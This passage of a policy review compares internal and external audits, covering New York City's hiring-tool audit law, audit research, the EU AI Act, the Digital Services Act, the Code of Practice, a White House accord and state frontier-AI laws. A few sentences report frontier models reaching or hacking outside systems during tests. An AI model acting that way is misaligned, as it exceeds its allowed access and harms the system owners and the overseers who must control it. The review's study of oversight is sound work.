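The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs qualify. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring its duties. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

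The same freedom could distort the published results. Of the 386 comparisons between groups in the reports the students found, 96% were consistent with the four-fifths rule. This may be because most hiring tools treat groups fairly evenly, or because some employers that received bad results decided that the law did not cover their tools and kept the audits private.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly in *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every published audit. They found 116, in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which removed the record needed to see whether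 their tools had improved.

Many of the audits revealed little about bias. Missing information about applicants was a particular problem. Suppose, for example, that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. But suppose another 40 applicants did not state their gender, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The women's true rate would then be 42 out of 140, or 30%, which is 60% of the men's. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many of the tools could be in breach of the rule.

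The required measurements can also fail to reflect how employers use a tool. If a tool gives applicants scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, groups could score above the median at equal rates but be interviewed at very unequal rates.

This law does not require an employer to change anything, even after a clear finding of bias, because it sets no minimum result. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool selects women at half the rate of men and keep using the tool, although it might then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

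For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because its definitions were unclear. Auditors also reported trouble obtaining the data they needed. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but they help explain why the published audits were so uneven.

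### Who checked the employers?

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also criticised how the city department handled complaints and how accurately it checked employers.

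*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT services company, reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The department had received only two complaints in two years.

The low number of complaints is unsurprising. Applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The department also had difficulty spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, so an employer that ignored the law completely was harder to catch than one that published a poor audit.

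The Comptroller's review was an external audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department committed to adopting most of its recommendations. They also predict stricter enforcement, but their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from it, so that prediction deserves some caution.

A promise to follow recommendations is also weaker evidence than a later check. City & State (2026) reports that, by April 2026, the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on how it governs its own use of AI. The city pointed out that its latest annual report had listed a record number of algorithmic tools, which may be progress but does not show that anyone controls the tools better.

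New York's experience is better evidence of how hard it is to get employers to commission audits than of the effects of good ones. None of these studies measured whether employers hired more fairly after an audit. To find out, researchers would need hiring records from before and after the audits, and similar records from employers that the law did not cover.

### Internal audit functions in other industries

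Most of the extensive research on internal audit concerns ordinary companies. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls, improved fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. Perceived risk may fall after an audit even if the actual risk does not.

Some of the research is closer to AI. Schuett cites a 2012 study by Steinbart and colleagues, which found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. Another study from that year linked the quality of such audits to the auditors' technical competence and their relationship with the people they audit. A frontier developer whose auditors know little about machine learning therefore has less reason to expect the same benefits.

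A link of this kind is hard to interpret, mainly because companies choose how much to invest in internal audit. Well-run companies may invest more and also have less fraud for other reasons. The invented figures below describe 200 companies in which internal audit has no effect on fraud. Fraud occurs at 5% of the well-run companies and 15% of the badly run ones, whether or not they have internal auditors.

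| Companies | With internal audit | Frauds among them | Without internal audit | Frauds among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 well-run companies | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 badly run companies | 20 | 3 | 80 | 12 |
| All 200 | 100 | 7 | 100 | 13 |

Companies with internal audit have 7 frauds and those without have 13, so a researcher who compared only the totals might wrongly conclude that internal audit nearly halves fraud. Comparing companies of similar size, industry and profitability removes some of this error. Good management probably matters most here, but it is harder to measure.

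Outcomes can also affect how much internal auditing a company does. A profitable company can afford more auditors, so internal audit would correlate with financial performance even if the auditors contributed nothing. A company that has just suffered a fraud may hire auditors in response, which would make internal audit look harmful.

Reported fraud is an ambiguous measure of what audits achieve. Good auditors may prevent fraud, which lowers the number of reported cases, but they also uncover fraud that would otherwise stay hidden, which raises it. The same problem would arise at an AI developer. If recorded safety incidents doubled in the year after it created an internal audit function, its models might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have started to notice incidents they had previously missed.

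A credit rating agency provides a more direct comparison, because two of its teams judged the same kind of product, complex bundles of debt. In a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, the agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This supports separating the people who check a product from the people who sell it, even inside one company. But the study measured the accuracy of the surveillance team's judgments, and more accurate judgments are of little use if the company publishes the other team's ratings.

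There is less evidence from AI companies. No frontier developer appears to have an internal audit function for its AI risk controls, so researchers have no obvious way to compare developers that have one with those that don't. Individual cases, such as the incident that Anthropic's employees discovered while preparing records for METR, show that internal checks can find serious problems, but a company decides which of these cases outsiders hear about.

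### How often AI audits have consequences

Birhane and colleagues looked for the consequences of audits in 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, and in the work of journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and governments. They found that some audits led to changes such as a redesigned product, a fine or a new policy, but describe such results as fairly uncommon.

Many academic audits did not seem intended to have consequences. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of abstracts of studies that examined particular products, models or algorithms. The researchers usually wanted to publish a paper, and few of them demanded specific changes.

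Journalists had the most visible effects. Work by ProPublica and The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured wealthy urban patients when allocating liver transplants. It also helped lead to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements.

Campaigners often went to court. The legal non-profit Foxglove sued the British government over an algorithm that sorted visa applications, and the government abandoned it. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithm-determined cuts to disability support. In these cases, as in Gujarat, somebody had the power to impose consequences on the organisation responsible.

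When an organisation changes its practices after an audit, it is difficult to say how much the audit contributed. HireVue, for example, commissioned a consultancy to audit its hiring software and set the audit's scope. The company later said it would stop using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. The audit, the complaint and the bad publicity may all have contributed to the decision.

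Birhane and colleagues think that an audit's goals, target and communication matter more than who conducts it or when. Internal auditors may fail to persuade managers to act, and companies can ignore external auditors altogether. This reading of the cases is plausible, but the paper does not test it statistically. The paper also counts hired outside firms as "internal", so it cannot show whether a developer's own employees have more influence than a consultancy.

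Their survey can't show how often audits succeed either. They chose prominent news outlets and campaign groups, whose best-known work is more likely to have had consequences than the average academic paper. They also relied on effects that the auditors or the press had recorded. If an internal auditor persuades an engineer to fix a model before release, there may be no public record of it, and the audit will seem to have achieved nothing.

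### Many proposals, few independent auditors

A more recent review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), suggests that researchers are still designing many AI audits rather than carrying them out. It examined audits of system integration, meaning how an AI model works with other software, people and its surroundings. For example, a hospital might use one model to summarise patient records and another to predict risk from the summaries. Each model could pass its own tests, but patients could still be harmed if the summaries left out something the second model needed.

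Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with such audits. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a new method instead of applying an existing one. Together, the 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and assessed 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. A hospital comparing two suppliers' audits might find that they measured different things.

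Most of the audits also lacked an independent external auditor. The auditor was not clearly identified in more than half of the documents, and in about two-thirds the work was split among several roles. Developers took part in 47% of the audits. Davis and colleagues warn that in such arrangements the auditor can effectively become the auditee. They report that nearly 75% of the audits took an internal approach, but they do not break that figure down, so it is best treated as approximate.

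They suspect limited access is one reason for this. Only about a quarter of the documents described any direct involvement by outside suppliers, even though many AI products depend on another company's model. In an audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, reliance on suppliers for models and training data limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

The review is relevant to both internal and external audits, but it describes how people design them and does not measure what they achieve. Its searches ended in November 2024, before the arrangements that brought METR and other assessors inside the largest developers. Because it covers only system integration, it cannot show how common independent auditors are in AI auditing as a whole.

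### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares what a developer corrects after internal and external audits of the same AI system. Experiments with planted faults show what auditors can find with different kinds of access, but they end when the auditors give their answer, so nobody in them has to delay a release or persuade an executive.

A better study would record whether the auditors found each fault, whether they reported it, whether the company corrected it, and whether the correction still worked six months later. Internal auditors might find more faults but have more trouble getting managers to correct them, and a study that measured only detection would not show this.

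A study comparing the effects of internal and external audits would struggle to get a large enough sample. Suppose companies corrected 50% of the faults that internal auditors reported and 70% of those that external auditors reported. Researchers would need about 90 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if many of the faults came from the same system. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so assigning each model to one kind of audit or the other would give researchers too few models to compare.

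A developer could, however, randomise something smaller, such as the exercises it uses to train a model or the software tools its AI agents use internally. It would assign some to its own auditors and others to outsiders, in random order, until all had been audited. Those still waiting could serve as a comparison group, showing how many faults engineers correct without an auditor.

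## How do laws and agreements divide the work between insiders and outsiders?

Lawmakers have divided audit work between insiders and outsiders in very different ways, without a study that compares the two. The European Union will let most makers of high-risk AI systems assess their own products, but it requires the largest online platforms to hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers that do not require an outside audit, but six companies have promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026.

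### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including rules on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Before a system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets these requirements. Annex III lists eight high-risk areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

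*Article 43* of the Act, which the European Commission has put online, sets out who assesses these systems. In seven of the eight areas, providers assess their own systems without any outside body. Only biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, may need one. Summaries of the Act sometimes wrongly give the impression that an outside body must approve every system in the eight areas.

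The Act calls self-assessment "internal control". The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out a brief procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system also complies. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

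Annex VI does not specify who inside the company must do this, so it could be an internal audit or only a team self-check. The procedure also does not require a report to the board. The provider signs a declaration that the system conforms, and keeps the documentation for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. Many assessments will probably have no outside reader unless something goes wrong. An authority that finds a fault can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and the provider may face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

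Laws differ on who must assess a tool that ranks job applicants and what the assessment covers. The maker can assess the tool itself under the AI Act, whereas an employer using a similar tool in New York City may need an independent auditor under Local Law 144. The New York audit is more independent but much narrower, because the auditor mainly compares selection rates between groups, while the AI Act also requires the maker to examine the training data, the documentation and the arrangements for human oversight.

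### When a notified body is necessary

For biometric systems, the choice of assessor depends on technical standards. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" that set out the Act's requirements in technical detail, and the Commission can issue common specifications as a substitute. A provider that has applied these in full may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied a standard only in part, or if neither standards nor specifications exist.

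Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can ask for the training and test data. If the provider's evidence does not satisfy it, it can demand more tests or run its own. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after other ways of verifying the system have failed. The Act thus gives some outside auditors a legal way to get the white-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted for them.

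If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for Annex III systems. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically and must assess later changes that could affect compliance. If the system fails, the notified body refuses the certificate and explains why. A provider whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before applying again.

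Providers can choose any notified body and normally pay its fees, an arrangement that produced lenient auditors in Gujarat. To limit this problem, the Act bars notified bodies from helping design or advising on the systems they assess, and national authorities can withdraw a body's approval. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, so under this procedure the provider can't choose its assessor.

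AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through the product's existing assessment procedure, and the notified bodies that assess the product also check the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following all the relevant standards. Manufacturers can use that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering every AI requirement for high-risk systems.

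The Act also addresses findings that become outdated. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. For example, a provider that documented in advance how its applicant-ranking tool would learn from new applications each month would not have to repeat the assessment every time. Adding an unplanned feature that scores video interviews might well require a new assessment.

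The Commission can change this division of work by extending the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will have little evidence about internal control for years, because the duties do not yet apply to providers.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The National Law Review reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online copy still shows the earlier wording, so some details of the procedure may have changed.

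### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately. The most capable ones count as posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers directly, without a notified body.

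In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter concerns who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The Code presumes that a company has allocated this responsibility properly if it makes the following arrangements, with some allowances for smaller firms:

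- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Executives in charge of research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work without running any of the business that creates the risk.
- Somebody such as a chief audit executive gives the board assurance that the whole process is adequate, with support from an internal audit function or its equivalent.

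This is close to the Three Lines Model, and it gives frontier developers a reason to create the unit that Schuett found missing in 2024. A company may still claim that another arrangement suits it better. Under the Code, companies should get external assurance about their processes only "as appropriate", so they have a lot of room to decide they need none.

The Code is stricter about outside tests of the models. As well as running its own tests, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk. A model is exempt if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The company is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few people do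 this work, so some companies may be unable to find a qualified evaluator, but a company could also fail to attract one because it offers poor terms.

After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for such research. The Code also bars companies from storing or analysing external evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without their permission. This addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern about companies watching an auditor's tests.

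The AI Office receives a report on each model and any available reports from the external evaluators, but the public may get only a summary. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office would find it hard to tell from a model report whether a company's internal audit function does any real auditing, so it would need to ask for the auditors' own findings.

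### A law that requires both

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, and puts the heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers AI that these services rely on, such as the system that chooses which videos people see. Services of that size must have both an internal compliance function and a yearly external audit.

Article 41 requires the company's internal compliance function to be independent of its operations and to have enough authority, staff and access to the management body to do its job. The head of the function reports directly to the management body, can warn it about risks, and cannot be removed without its approval. The compliance officers monitor whether the company follows the law, check that it has identified and reported its risks, and organise its part in the external audit. They are therefore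 in a good position to do the kind of dry run that Anthropic's staff did for METR.

These compliance officers belong to the second line in the Three Lines Model. The law does not require a separate internal audit function to check their work, and an outside auditor has to do that instead.

Under Article 37, the company pays for an independent audit at least once a year. It must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The company chooses the auditor, but the law restricts the choice in several ways:

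- For 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the company other services related to the subject of the audit.
- The same auditor may not do the job for more than ten consecutive years.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. The Commission and a national regulator receive both this report and the auditor's. The company must also publish both within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential information from the public versions.

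After a negative opinion, the Commission must still establish a breach before it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, followed the Commission's own investigation. One of the breaches was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. The Act therefore also protects some unsolicited audits, which a system of company-appointed auditors might otherwise crowd out.

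No other regime described here says as much about both who may carry out the audit and who reads the result.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the main national arrangement for frontier developers is a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. It followed a series of incidents in which models from several of these companies had reached outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company should establish:

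- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that somebody corrects any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company corrects the faults they find.

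On paper, this is the fullest division of work in any of these regimes. The internal team could become the internal audit function that Schuett proposed, because its findings go to a board committee. But the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* does not require the team to be separate from the people who run the controls. It also makes the team responsible for ensuring "that any issues are remediated", whereas an internal auditor would normally leave that to management and check the result.

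The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, and agreed on five deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance. The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI.

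An audit needs criteria, but under these dates a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could usefully spend January learning how the company works, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be judging its own work.

The purpose of the external audit has also become less clear. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". In the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. An auditor could claim to monitor safety by testing a finished model every few months, without checking whether the company's own monitoring would have caught a fault.

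The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the four layers commits a company to publish the findings or send them to the government. A company could therefore meet every existing deadline while the public learns only that it hired auditors.

### A voluntary promise and its critics

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and so would gain from stricter rules for auditors. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. She describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, tests only within it and writes a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

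Desai's commercial interest does not make her objection wrong. The Digital Services Act has rules on most of these points, and the signatories could adopt them without waiting for Congress. Desai also wants auditors to state what they excluded and to submit to independent quality reviews. She adds that small developers must be able to afford to meet the standards, or they would remain outside the system. A few weeks of testing and a year of wide access would both satisfy the accord, so the companies could also say which of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels their auditors are aiming for.

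Other critics think better auditing rules would not be enough. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments. He quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society. Pascal considers legal liability and regulation essential because the public bears the harm from developers' unsafe decisions. Because others bear that harm, developers also have a financial reason to choose a cheap audit.

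Critics gained another argument on the day of the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, insiders had noticed a danger but could not make executives act. The accord's board committee could help, provided the internal team can reach it without going through those executives.

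Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, which is a reason to rely on insiders. But METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can do so when a company cooperates. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

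Two signatories, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, more modestly called the accord "a start". Its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the EU's high-risk rules will start more than three years after the AI Act became law. Congress is deadlocked, and Duball reports that the Speaker of the House considers an earlier set of its proposals obsolete because the technology has advanced so much. A voluntary scheme's methods can also change as auditors learn what works. These are good reasons for starting with a promise, but not for keeping the results private. Publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the work and a summary of the findings would take little effort and let outsiders judge whether the promise meant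 much.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and describe the internal governance that will ensure they follow it.

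The law does not require an outside audit. A developer must explain in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and must report with each new frontier model how much third-party evaluators were involved. It could apparently comply by disclosing that they were hardly involved. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

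SB 53 does more for insiders. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and must regularly tell directors and officers about the reports, so a warning has some chance of reaching the board. Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders may never get to test.

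The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue. The same company could face a fine of about $300 million under the AI Act's 3% limit.

SB 53 could nevertheless give the White House accord some legal force. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if a developer included the accord's external audit in its framework, California could enforce what had been a voluntary promise. Companies may keep the wording vague to avoid this.

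New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, lets companies decide whether to hire an outside auditor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to the California law. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

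Duball reports that other state legislation has concentrated on narrower subjects, especially chatbots and automated decisions about people. One such set of rules, from California's privacy regulator, took effect in January 2026. It requires a yearly cybersecurity audit for businesses whose handling of personal data creates significant security risks, but allows the auditor to be an employee. An internal auditor must be impartial and report to an executive who is not directly responsible for cybersecurity. The largest businesses must complete their first audits by April 2028. A similar rule for AI would at least stop a company from counting a team's check of its own work as an audit.

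Lawsuits may also push developers towards better audits, since both sides can use the records. Duball mentions a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The regimes in December 2026

| Regime | Internal check | External check | Who sees the results | If the company fails | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control (Annex VI) | The provider assesses its own system | None before sale | The provider; authorities on request | No lawful sale until corrected; later withdrawal or fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems |
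| EU AI Act, notified body (Annex VII) | The provider prepares the documentation and runs a quality system | A notified body, or a public authority for police and migration uses | The provider and the assessor; authorities on request | No certificate, so no lawful sale; the same fines | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone biometric systems |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Board oversight, a risk executive and an internal audit function or equivalent | Independent model tests, with exemptions; wider assurance "as appropriate" | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Restriction or withdrawal of the model; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching the Act | Voluntary code; the Commission has enforced the underlying duties since August 2026 |
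| EU Digital Services Act | An independent compliance function | A yearly audit by a firm the company hires | Regulators; the public, with redactions | A response within a month; fines up to 6% of turnover if the Commission finds a breach | In force |
| White House accord | Internal controls and a team that checks them | An external auditor or evaluator | A board committee | No stated penalty | Voluntary; deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
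| California SB 53 | A published framework, internal governance and a channel for employees' reports | None required; the company discloses any use of third parties | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state receives risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework | None required | The public sees the framework; the state receives incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
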